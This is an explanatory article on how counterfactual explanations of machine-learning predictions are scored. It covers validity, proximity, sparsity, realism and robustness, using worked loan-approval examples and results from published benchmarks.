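# How counterfactual explanations are evaluated: validity, proximity, realism and R²

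## Counterfactual explanations and what it means to score them

A counterfactual explanation of a single prediction is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different, specified output. In the stock example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank turns down a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have got the loan. The refused application is the original input, and approval is the target class, the output that the changed version must produce. When a model predicts a number instead of a class, the target is a value or a range.

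The applicant learns nothing from this about the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters. Wachter and colleagues counted that as an advantage. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again, and they argued that none of these aims requires conveying the model's internal logic. They were mainly concerned with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and found no binding right in it to an account of that logic. The format gained some support in February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case on automated credit assessment. The court held that it can be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation.

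For almost any refusal, though, many changed versions would have led to approval, and some are much better than others. Researchers score them on whether the prediction flips, how much had to change, and whether the changed case could occur. Some evaluations also use R², which measures how well one set of numbers predicts another.

### A loan decision with two features

The scores are easiest to follow on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender approves an application if income minus debt is at least 3, counting both in units of €10,000. An applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2. The difference is 1, and the lender refuses. Four changed versions of the application are on offer as explanations:

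| Candidate | Income | Debt | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.5 | €5,000 more income, €5,000 less debt |
| B | 4 | 1 | €10,000 more income, €10,000 less debt |
| C | 5 | 2 | €20,000 more income, the same debt |
| D | 6 | 1.5 | €30,000 more income, €5,000 less debt |

The lender's records also hold three approved customers, whose incomes and debts are (6, 1.5), (6.5, 2) and (7, 1).

People may disagree about which candidate explanation is best. An applicant who would rather change one thing than two may choose a different candidate from an auditor who distrusts profiles that match no real customer. A program that generates explanations needs a way to choose between them, so it has to score each candidate with a number.

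### The objective of Wachter and colleagues

Wachter and colleagues did it by turning ordinary training round. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts a model's weights until the predictions fit; they held the weights fixed and adjusted the input. For an original input $x$, a model $f$ and a target output $y'$, they look for the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

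The first term is the squared difference between the model's output for the changed input $x'$ and the target output. The second is the distance between $x'$ and the original input. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

The loan example shows why $\lambda$ has to grow. Suppose the model's score is income minus debt, the target is 3, and the distance is the sum of the two changes. If the application is unchanged, the gap is 2 and the distance is zero, so the loss is $4\lambda$. Raising the score by $t$, through more income or less debt, gives a loss of $\lambda(2-t)^2 + t$, which is smallest when the remaining gap is $1/(2\lambda)$. (If $\lambda$ is below $1/4$, the loss is smallest with no change.) With $\lambda = 1$ the search stops at a score of 2.5, and the lender would still refuse; with $\lambda = 10$ it stops at 2.95. The gap vanishes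 only as $\lambda$ grows without limit, which is why the formula maximises over $\lambda$. In practice, Wachter and colleagues raise $\lambda$ step by step and stop when the output is close enough to the target. In their diabetes example, the target was a risk score of 0.5 and the explanations they print reach 0.51.

That first term became the criterion of validity, which records only whether the model gives the counterfactual the target output. The term itself, a squared gap, also penalises overshooting, so an application with a score of 5 would count as badly as the refused one with a score of 1, although the lender would approve it.

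The distance term became proximity. As a first choice, to refine for each task, the article recommends

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, measures how much that feature typically varies in the data. Dividing by it lets a volatile feature move further at the same cost. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions in which most features do not move at all. Wachter and colleagues wanted this effect because short explanations are easier to read, and later authors made it a criterion of its own, sparsity.

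The objective has no term for whether $x'$ could exist, and this caused a problem in their first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, although the data code race as 0 or 1. They fixed this by running the search with race set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and keeping the closer result. This enforces a known coding rule but doesn't rule out combinations of values that are each permissible but never occur together.

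### The criteria and their names

*CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), describes how later work added criteria because the original two, validity and proximity, often give unrealistic or impractical results on their own. The usual criteria are now as follows.

- Validity is whether the model gives the counterfactual the target output.
- Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual; smaller is better.
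- Sparsity is the number or share of features that changed; fewer is better.
- Realism is how likely the counterfactual is under the distribution of real data.
- Actionability is whether the person could make the changes, which rules out a new country of birth.
- Coverage, which applies only to methods, is the share of inputs for which a method returns any counterfactual at all.

Proximity and sparsity are both meant to keep the change minimal, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, groups them under that aim. A counterfactual can still score well on only one of them, on sparsity if it makes one large change or on proximity if it makes ten tiny ones.

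Much of the literature calls realism "plausibility". *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the software package of that name, defines a plausible counterfactual as a realistic one, meaning that it lies close to the data manifold (the region of feature space where real cases lie). *CONFEX* (2025), a paper on a method for generating counterfactuals, also links plausibility to closeness to the data distribution. The term can be confusing because "plausible" also has an everyday meaning. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods and found "plausible" used to mean close to the original input, changing the right features, or faithful to the data. Most of this work had not tested whether people found the results plausible.

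Authors also disagree about which criteria define a counterfactual and which only measure its quality. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reserves the word for the closest input that gets a different output, because a reader takes every change shown to be a cause. If a close but not closest version of a loan application also switches the applicant's gender, gender will look like a reason for the refusal even when the model ignores it. Dandl and colleagues accept any point that fulfils at least some of the desired properties. This looser usage suits scoring better, because a property that every counterfactual has by definition cannot be used to rank them. However, it means that a changed input that fails to get the target output is called an "invalid counterfactual", even though strictly speaking it is not a counterfactual.

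### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change usually means nothing to people and may be invisible to them. Finding an adversarial example, like finding a counterfactual explanation, involves searching for a small change to the input that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", though they noted that the usual attacks spread small changes over many variables, whereas a readable explanation changes few. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

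Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. An image classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but given a picture of a 3, one could still search for the most similar picture that it labels 9. He adds a lesser difference, which is that an adversarial example still works if it is somewhat further from the original than necessary, while extra distance spoils a counterfactual.

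The argument seems right, but it doesn't explain why the same optimisation yields readable advice on loan data and meaningless speckle on images. Freiesleben attributes this to the size of the input space. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and the classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with another label probably lies where the training data give the model no basis for its label. This is less likely in tables with a few meaningful columns. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, attributes the difference to different aims, since attackers want a change that nobody notices and seldom consider whether the result resembles real data or whether anyone could act on it.

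A successful adversarial attack on an image scores perfectly on validity and very well on proximity, so an evaluation that uses only these two terms of the original objective cannot distinguish an explanation from an attack. Checking for misclassification does not easily solve this, because a hypothetical loan applicant has no true label to compare with the prediction. Measuring realism catches some of these cases, but it will miss others if Freiesleben is correct that the dangerous adversarial examples are often realistic inputs absent from the model's training data.

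### Explaining a model and advising a person

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on decision-making and causality, gives the example of a homeowner called Mario whose bank has refused him a loan for a renovation. He may want to know why the bank refused or how to get approved next time. The same counterfactual can sometimes answer both questions, but not always.

The law-school experiment shows where it fails. For one student Wachter and colleagues obtained the explanation that a higher exam score together with a different race would have produced an average prediction. As advice this is useless. As an account of the model it is about the most important thing the student could learn, because it shows that the prediction depended on race and gives grounds for a challenge. A score for actionability would mark it down. (The inference runs one way only: a counterfactual that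 leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.)

Good advice depends on how changing one feature affects the others, which a counterfactual doesn't show. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and a lender that requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance without further effort, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000. An applicant who followed the salary counterfactual would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. In other cases, the suggested change may not be enough. Moving a rice paddy uphill may seem to improve the predicted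 yield, but the higher site is colder, so the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ in the counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if those features have no effect on any others.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their method treats features as independent. They replied that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to a lay reader, and that counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their records, where independence is a sensible assumption. This defends the counterfactual as an explanation of the model, but it does not answer Karimi and colleagues, whose objection concerns what happens when someone acts on it. A small distance between feature values is weak evidence that the change is easy to make.

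### One example, a method or a reader

A score can describe a single counterfactual, such as candidate B, or the method that produced it, and the same word is often used for both. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses "validity" both for whether one counterfactual achieves the desired outcome and for the proportion of people in a dataset whose counterfactual does. Methods need to be scored across a dataset because a few well-chosen examples are weak evidence of how well a method works. Furman and colleagues compare 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models, data splits and metric definitions throughout, since a difference in any of these could be mistaken for a difference between methods.

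When a metric is averaged over many inputs, evaluators must decide how to treat those for which the method found no valid counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran one established method on three datasets and obtained valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the inputs in each: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 heart patients. *CONFEX* excludes invalid counterfactuals when computing its other metrics, and flags any method whose validity falls below 90%. Without such a flag, a method that succeeds only on the easy cases can seem better than it is, because its average distance leaves out the hard ones.

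No metric calculated on a counterfactual directly measures what a reader learns from it. Liedeker and colleagues computed seven metrics for 85 counterfactuals, asked 167 people to rate the same explanations for qualities such as understandability and satisfaction, and tested how well the metrics predicted the ratings. Even these ratings do not prove that a reader learned something, since earlier studies cited in their paper found that counterfactuals can improve comprehension without raising trust or satisfaction, and vice versa. When Keane and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, researchers had tested only 21% of methods on users, so computed scores were the only evidence for the rest.

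## Measuring whether the prediction flips

Three of the four candidates in the loan example would get the application approved. B and C bring income minus debt to exactly 3 and D brings it to 4.5, but A reaches only 2, which the lender would still refuse. A method that returned these four counterfactuals would have a validity, or flip rate, of 75%. For $n$ counterfactuals $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ with target classes $y'_1,\dots,y'_n$, the formula is

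$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'_i\bigr]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model $f$ gives the counterfactual its target class and 0 otherwise.

### Variants of the flip rate

Some evaluators count a change to any other class as a success, using the condition $f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)$. With two classes this makes no difference, but it does if a lender can also refer an application to a loan officer. A profile that leads to a referral doesn't answer an applicant who asks what would have led to approval, yet it counts as a success. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes "target class validity" as the share of counterfactuals that the classifier puts in the target class, but its formula counts any change of class. Comparing flip rates across papers on problems with many classes therefore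 requires checking which version each paper computed.

A flip rate also treats an approval with probability 0.51 exactly like one with probability 0.99. Soft validity replaces the yes-or-no count with the rise in the probability of the target class $t_i$:

$$\text{soft validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;P(t_i\mid x'_i)-P(t_i\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The choice of $t_i$ turns out to matter a lot. In tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.core*, part of a Python package for evaluating counterfactuals for time series, $t_i$ is the class that the model predicts for the counterfactual, whether or not anyone asked for that class. Suppose a model gives a refused application a 40% chance of approval, and the "counterfactual" lowers this to 10%. The prediction is still refusal, so refusal becomes the target. Its probability has risen from 60% to 90%, and the explanation earns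 0.3 for making things worse. A change that lifts approval from 5% to 45%, a near miss, earns nothing. Using the requested class as $t_i$ would fix both cases. (The documentation of the class also gives the hard flip rate as the default, while the code defaults to the soft one.)

### Regression

A model that predicts a number has no classes to flip between, so evaluators usually measure how far the new prediction is from a target value. Furman and colleagues ask each method to raise the original prediction by 20% of the target variable's range, and report the mean absolute error between the new prediction and the requested one. Unlike with the flip rate, lower values are better.

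The error is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the benchmark, where target variables run from 0 to 1, a method that returned every input unchanged would score 0.2. The two methods that Furman and colleagues compare score about 0.1, so they miss by half the requested change on average. That average could mean that every prediction moved halfway to its target, or that half of them reached their targets and the rest never moved.

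Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, used a different measure for a model that estimates age from a photograph of a face. They edited young faces towards a predicted age of 80 and old faces towards 10, and stopped each search once the prediction came within 0.05 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1. Because regression has no fixed threshold for counting a flip, they trained a second age regressor and measured the mean absolute difference between the two models' predictions for the edited faces, which they call the Oracle MAE. A method that edits pixels scored 0.260, and one that edits a compressed representation of the face scored 0.184.

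Both gaps are several times the stopping tolerance, which suggests that part of the apparent ageing or rejuvenation affected only the prediction of the model being explained. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement, since two regressors will also differ on unedited photographs. The Oracle MAE also doesn't take the requested value into account, so an unedited photograph would score perfectly if the two regressors agreed on it. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a check that the first model's prediction reached that value.

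### Missing counterfactuals and search budgets

The $n$ in the flip-rate formula often counts the counterfactuals a method returned, and not the people who needed one. Suppose two methods each receive 100 refused applications:

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactuals returned | 60 | 100 |
| Returned and approved by the model | 57 | 80 |
| Validity | 95% | 80% |
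| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Applicants with a valid counterfactual | 57% | 80% |

P leaves 43 applicants without a usable explanation and Q leaves only 20, although P looks clearly better on validity alone. The bottom row multiplies validity by coverage, which gives the figure an applicant would care about. Counting a missing counterfactual as a failure in the flip rate gives the same figure, but doesn't show whether a method returns wrong answers or none.

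*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), a benchmark of six robust methods and two baselines, reports the two rates separately. Its coverage rate counts only candidates that differ from the original input, so a method gets no credit for returning it unchanged. One method, ROAR-LIME, had full coverage on a wine-quality dataset, but the model put only 72.8% of the method's candidates in the target class. Another, APΔS, returned nothing for 9.6% of the inputs in a breast-cancer dataset.

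APΔS failed to answer 43 requests, all because the search hit a 30-second time limit. Coverage therefore depends partly on the time limit, and so does validity when a failed search returns its last attempt. For example, a program might raise income by €5,000 at a time until the lender approves. The applicant from the loan example, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, needs four steps. A second applicant, with an income of 1 (€10,000) and a debt of 3, needs ten. The program's validity is 50% with a limit of five steps and 100% with a limit of ten. Raising the limit leaves the first applicant's explanation unchanged and tells the second that an income of €60,000 would have sufficed. Validity has doubled without any explanation becoming more useful. If one method is allowed more steps than another, a difference in their validity may therefore reflect the limits rather than the methods.

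### Flips that only one model accepts

A change can flip the prediction and still be uninformative, as with adversarial examples. Hvilshøj and colleagues studied how often ordinary metrics miss this. They compared three methods: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by typical examples of the target class, and their own generative method, which makes larger but more realistic changes.

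In one example from Hvilshøj and colleagues, the original image is a handwritten 7 and the target is 9. The counterfactual that still looks like a 7 has a distance score about ten times better than the one that looks like a 9, because it changed so little. Across the digit dataset, the gradient search made changes about a sixth as large as the generative method's. It also got a better Fréchet Inception Distance, a realism score that compares whole sets of images, although they judged its digits less realistic by eye. On photographs of faces, this score ranked the methods as they expected, but two other realism scores barely separated the methods.

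Their remedy rests on an assumption: tiny adversarial changes exploit quirks of one model, so a second model should not fall for them. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals $C$ on which the explained model $f$ and a separately trained classifier $o$, the oracle, agree:

$$\text{oracle score}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(c)=o(c)\bigr]$$

Hvilshøj and colleagues compute it only on counterfactuals that changed the first model's prediction, so with two classes agreement means that both models see the target class. On the faces, the search guided by typical examples had a flip rate of 81%, but the oracle accepted only 33% of its flips. The gradient search had a flip rate of 96% and an oracle score of 83%, and the generative method had 99% and 90%. (The generative method explained a different kind of classifier from the other two, so some of its lead may come from the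 architecture, as they acknowledge.)

The score depends heavily on the choice of oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the digit images and trained new models on them, the gradient search's oracle score fell from 73% to 48% on the same counterfactuals, while the other two methods' scores changed by about one percentage point. An adversarial change can also flip both models' predictions, in which case the oracle score counts it as a success.

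A deeper problem with oracle scores is that an explanation is supposed to describe one particular model, including its quirks. An oracle that ignored race might well have rejected the law-school counterfactual that exposed the model's reliance on race. Ha and Bender found something similar when one of their methods kept adding glasses to make faces look older. They used a separate image editor to put glasses on people in other photographs, and the model's age estimates rose by seven years on average. The glasses were a correct clue to how that model worked, even if a second regressor would have responded to them differently. A low oracle score is a reason to look more closely at a counterfactual, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

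The Label Variation Score gives more detail about what changed. (The introduction to the paper by Hvilshøj and colleagues calls it the Latent Variable Score.) It requires data with several labels per image, such as "makeup", "lipstick" and "smiling", and a separate oracle $o_l$ for each label $l$:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\bigl(o_l(x),\,o_l(x')\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test images and $d_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A counterfactual that adds makeup should score high on makeup, and may reasonably score high on lipstick, but should leave smiling unchanged.

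Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the score on artificial images in which a few coloured pixels in the corner determine the label and the handwritten digit is irrelevant. Their generative method changed the corner and scored zero for the digit. The other two methods also changed the digit and got nonzero scores for it. This is stronger evidence than the results on faces because the images were designed with a known correct answer. Few loan datasets have the extra labels the score needs.

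Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, test whether a new classifier can learn from counterfactuals what the target class looks like. For a classifier that separates smiling from non-smiling faces, they turn real non-smiling faces into "smiling" counterfactuals. They then train a second classifier on the real non-smiling faces and the counterfactuals, and test both classifiers on the same real photographs. The classifier discrepancy is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's. If the counterfactuals only add speckle to the original faces, the second classifier learns to detect speckle and does badly on real smiles.

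With 5,000 images per class, the discrepancy was 0.26 when the method lacked a term that keeps images close to real data, and 0.08 when it included the term. For skin lesions, where the counterfactuals turned melanomas into moles, the discrepancy fell from 0.25 to 0.11. The versions with lower discrepancy also made larger changes. Classifier discrepancy can only be measured for a method as a whole, and it doesn't check whether each counterfactual still resembles its original, so a generator that replaced every face with a realistic smiling face of a different person might score well.

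### Validity after the model changes

An applicant may need a year to raise their income or pay off a debt, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Suppose retraining moves the threshold in the loan example from 3 to 3.2. B and C now fail because they sit exactly on the old threshold, which is where a search for the smallest sufficient change tends to stop. D, at 4.5, still passes, so validity falls from 75% to 25%.

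What survives depends on how the model changes. If the lender instead counts debt one and a half times and lowers the threshold to 2.5, B scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and still passes, while C scores 5 − 3 = 2 and fails. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore define the robustness of a counterfactual relative to a stated distribution $Q$ of possible future models:

$$R_Q(x')=\Pr_{f\sim Q}\bigl[f(x')=y'\bigr]$$

In one study, researchers trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included resampled training data, flipped labels, a new architecture, a new random starting point for training, and small random shifts in the network's parameters. The researchers generated each counterfactual once and then tested it on all the changed versions.

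The ranking of methods varied across the eight kinds of change. APΔS has a probabilistic guarantee against small parameter shifts. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived these shifts, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the figures were 96% and 50%. The small shifts altered under 1% of the models' predictions on test data, while the new starting points altered 4.6%, so a guarantee of this kind covers the mildest change in the benchmark. The most stable method was RobX, whose survival rate never fell below 99.4%, but in its stricter setting it also required the largest changes to the input.

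Robustness scores, like validity scores, depend on which counterfactuals are included in the denominator. On the wine data, an average of 93.1% of ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals remained valid, close to the figures for the better methods. Counting invalid candidates as failures lowers ROAR-LIME's figure to 67.8%, below that of a baseline that uses the nearest suitable real example.

Several methods try to build in a safety margin. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has the user set a minimum average probability of the target class across an ensemble of models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, work with a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed set. They look for counterfactuals whose average probability of the target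 class is at least $1-\delta$ and whose probability varies little across the plausible weights. If new data then change the distribution over weights, they prove that

$$p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')\;\ge\;(1-\delta)-2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over weights is from the old one. With $\delta=0.05$, the probability starts at 0.95 or higher. It stays above 0.5 as long as the square root is below 0.225, which means a divergence below about 0.101. (The factor of 2 is more cautious than necessary. For a quantity between 0 and 1 the inequality holds without it, and the permitted divergence rises to 0.405.)

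The guarantee depends on the size of a future update, which nobody knows when the applicant receives the explanation. Duell and Fan tested it only on very small updates. They trained a network on 95% of the breast-cancer data, then added 1% at a time, adjusting only the final layer at a very low learning rate. In the five updates they list, the counterfactual's probability never fell below 0.997 and the bound never fell below 0.968. The divergences were over 200 times smaller than the 0.101 in the worked example. Duell and Fan acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only if updates are small, so it offers little to an applicant whose lender retrains from scratch.

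They also compared their method with two other Bayesian ones on five datasets. Its validity ranged from 86.8% to 100% and was usually the highest or close to it, though one of the other methods did better on spam e-mails under both versions of the model. This comparison included counterfactuals that missed the thresholds for probability and variance, so it tests the search method, not the guarantee.

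### Several equally good models

A counterfactual can fail even if the lender never updates its model. Training on the same data can produce several models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that early work found standard counterfactuals fragile in this situation. If there is no good reason to prefer one of the models, a counterfactual that is valid for only one is hard to rely on.

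Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, measures validity separately for each model and searches for counterfactuals that do well on all of them. The search produces a Pareto front, a set of counterfactuals in which none can improve one model's prediction without worsening another's. One experiment used a survey of 500 Japanese high-school students and looked for changes in teaching and study habits that would make the predicted standardised achievement score as high as possible. Counterfactuals optimised for a linear model alone reached an average predicted score of 106, although no student in the survey scored above 85. Counterfactuals optimised for three models together reached a much more believable 55 to 63, depending on the model, against a survey average of 51.

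Checking whether an improvement is real requires knowing the true relationship between inputs and output, so Kinjo also ran two simulations with known formulas. He reports a "True Improvement Ratio", which he describes as the share of counterfactuals that improve the outcome. In the first simulation, the ratio was 1.00 for a search over two models together and for a search on one neural network, but only 0.85 for a search over four models. In the second, it was between 0.88 and 0.91 for searches over two, three or four models, and between 0.71 and 0.88 for searches on one.

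These ratios are hard to interpret because the printed formula counts cases in which the model's prediction exceeds the true value, which would measure overprediction rather than improvement. The paper also gives identical accuracy figures for the first simulation and the student survey. One set is probably a mistake, which matters because the method chooses its models by accuracy. The results suggest that requiring models to agree makes predictions less exaggerated, but they are weak evidence that the resulting advice works better in practice.

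## Measuring how much was changed

Of the three candidates that get the loan approved, D asks for €30,000 more income and B for only €10,000 more. Validity scores them alike, so evaluators also measure the size of the change. The simplest measures compare the original input $x$ with the counterfactual $x'$ feature by feature:

$$L_1=\sum_k|x_k-x'_k|\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_k(x_k-x'_k)^2}\qquad L_0=\#\{k: x_k\neq x'_k\}$$

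L1 adds up the absolute changes and L2 is the straight-line distance. L0 counts the features that changed, which makes it the usual score for sparsity. The refused applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, so the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Income, debt | L1 | L2 | Features changed | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | no |
| B | 4, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | yes |
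| C | 5, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| D | 6, 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.04 | 2 | yes |

A has the smallest distances only because it doesn't reach approval. Among the valid candidates, B and C tie on L1. B has the smaller L2 distance, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two smaller ones with the same total. C is sparser, because it leaves the debt unchanged. The explanation the applicant receives therefore depends on which formula is used.

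L0 counts even negligible changes to continuous features. If a program returned C with a debt of 1.9999 instead of 2, the count would double over a difference of €1, so evaluators need a tolerance below which a change doesn't count. Categories can also inflate the count. Many programs store "renting" and "owning" as two columns of zeros and ones, so a move from one to the other counts as two changes.

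### Units and scaling

Income and debt are both in euros, but when features have different units, the choice of units can change which counterfactual has the smaller unscaled L1 distance. A ranking that depends on this choice is meaningless. Suppose another lender looks at income and years in the current job, and either €2,000 more income or ten more years would be enough for approval. With income in euros, the distances are 2,000 and 10, so the ten years count as the smaller change. With income in thousands of euros, the distances are 2 and 10, so the raise counts as the smaller change.

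Wachter and colleagues avoid this by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k=\mathrm{median}_i\,\bigl|X_{ik}-\mathrm{median}_j\,X_{jk}\bigr|$$

Here $X_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $i$ in the data. Take five customers with incomes of €20,000, €26,000, €30,000, €38,000 and €60,000. The median is €30,000, their distances from it are €10,000, €4,000, €0, €8,000 and €30,000, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is €8,000. If the same customers have spent 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 years in their jobs, the MAD for years is 4. The raise now counts as 2,000/8,000 = 0.25 and the ten years as 10/4 = 2.5, whatever units are used for income and time.

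Extreme values barely affect the MAD. If the richest customer earned €600,000, the MAD would still be €8,000. But it is zero whenever more than half the people share a value, as they might for the number of missed payments, and the formula then divides by zero. Scaling by the MAD can also break ties. If the MAD were 2 for income and 1 for debt in the original loan example, B's distance would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and C's would be 1.

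Categories such as housing status have no median. Gower distance handles mixed data by giving each of the $p$ features a score between 0 and 1 and taking the average:

$$d_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=\begin{cases}|x_k-x'_k|/\mathrm{range}_k & \text{numerical}\\ 0 \text{ if equal, } 1 \text{ if different} & \text{categorical}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a counterfactual changes "renting" to "owning" and adds €20,000 of income, incomes in the data span €200,000, and a third feature stays the same. The Gower distance is (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. Any change of category counts as much as crossing the entire income range, so a search that minimises this distance tends to favour numerical changes. The range depends on the extreme values. If one new customer stretched it to €2 million, the same raise would add 0.01 to the sum instead of 0.1. *Fair Recourse for All* uses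 Gower distance for proximity and L0 for sparsity.

DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists several alternatives in its online catalogue of explanation metrics and warns that the choice among them can significantly affect results. One is the quantile shift, which measures how far a person moves up or down the ranking of everyone in the data. By this measure, a €10,000 raise counts for a lot in the middle of the income distribution, where it moves a person past many others, and for little near the top.

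### Images, text and sequences

Distances between raw pixels match human perception poorly. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value, but a viewer would barely notice. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) describe a method that edits a compressed version of an image and then uses a decoder to fill in the fine detail. On a large set of photographs, its L1 distance was about 12,000, against 5,038 for a method that searches only a small region around the original. They attribute the gap partly to the refilled detail, which has little to do with the explanation.

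LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a trained image network, compares the network's internal activations at several layers instead of comparing pixels, and weights the differences to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. Lower values mean more similar images. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) reports L1, L2 and LPIPS for counterfactuals of scanned documents, and the three measures sometimes rank methods differently. On one dataset, it compares two methods using three classifiers. For two of the classifiers, one method had the lower L1, the other had the lower L2, and their LPIPS values were equal to two decimal places. The margins were under 3%, so the methods seem to have been about equally close to the original images.

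The measures also vary with what the images show. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, list the usual choices. For faces, these include:

- Face verification accuracy is the share of pairs in which a face-recognition network judges the original and the counterfactual to be the same person.
- Face similarity compares the network's encodings of the two faces directly, without a yes-or-no threshold.
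- The mean number of attributes changed relies on an oracle that detects traits such as smiling.

For general scenes, evaluators often compare encodings from SimSiam, a network trained without labels.

Farid and colleagues compared methods for adding or removing a smile. Two versions of one method both had a verification accuracy of 100%, but their face similarities were 0.894 and 0.844, so the continuous score distinguished versions that the threshold could not. They also point out that a bad attribute count, like a bad oracle score, may reflect a fault in the classifier rather than in the explanation.

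Learned distances can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that the features of a standard classifier share its weaknesses, so a tiny, meaningless perturbation can distort the distance as well as the prediction. They use features from networks trained to resist such attacks. They also measure along a path of generated images from the original to the counterfactual, adding up the squared change in features at each step. Because of the squaring, a path with one abrupt jump has a larger total than a path with even steps.

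Some methods use a learned distance both to produce counterfactuals and to score them. *CounterFlow* (2026), for example, pairs training images from two classes by how close they are in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Such methods are harder to compare with others because they tend to score well on the distance used to build them.

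All these distances are smallest when the image is unchanged. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) therefore uses counterfactual latent divergence, which favours an image that has moved far enough from the original class but not as far as other real images of the target class.

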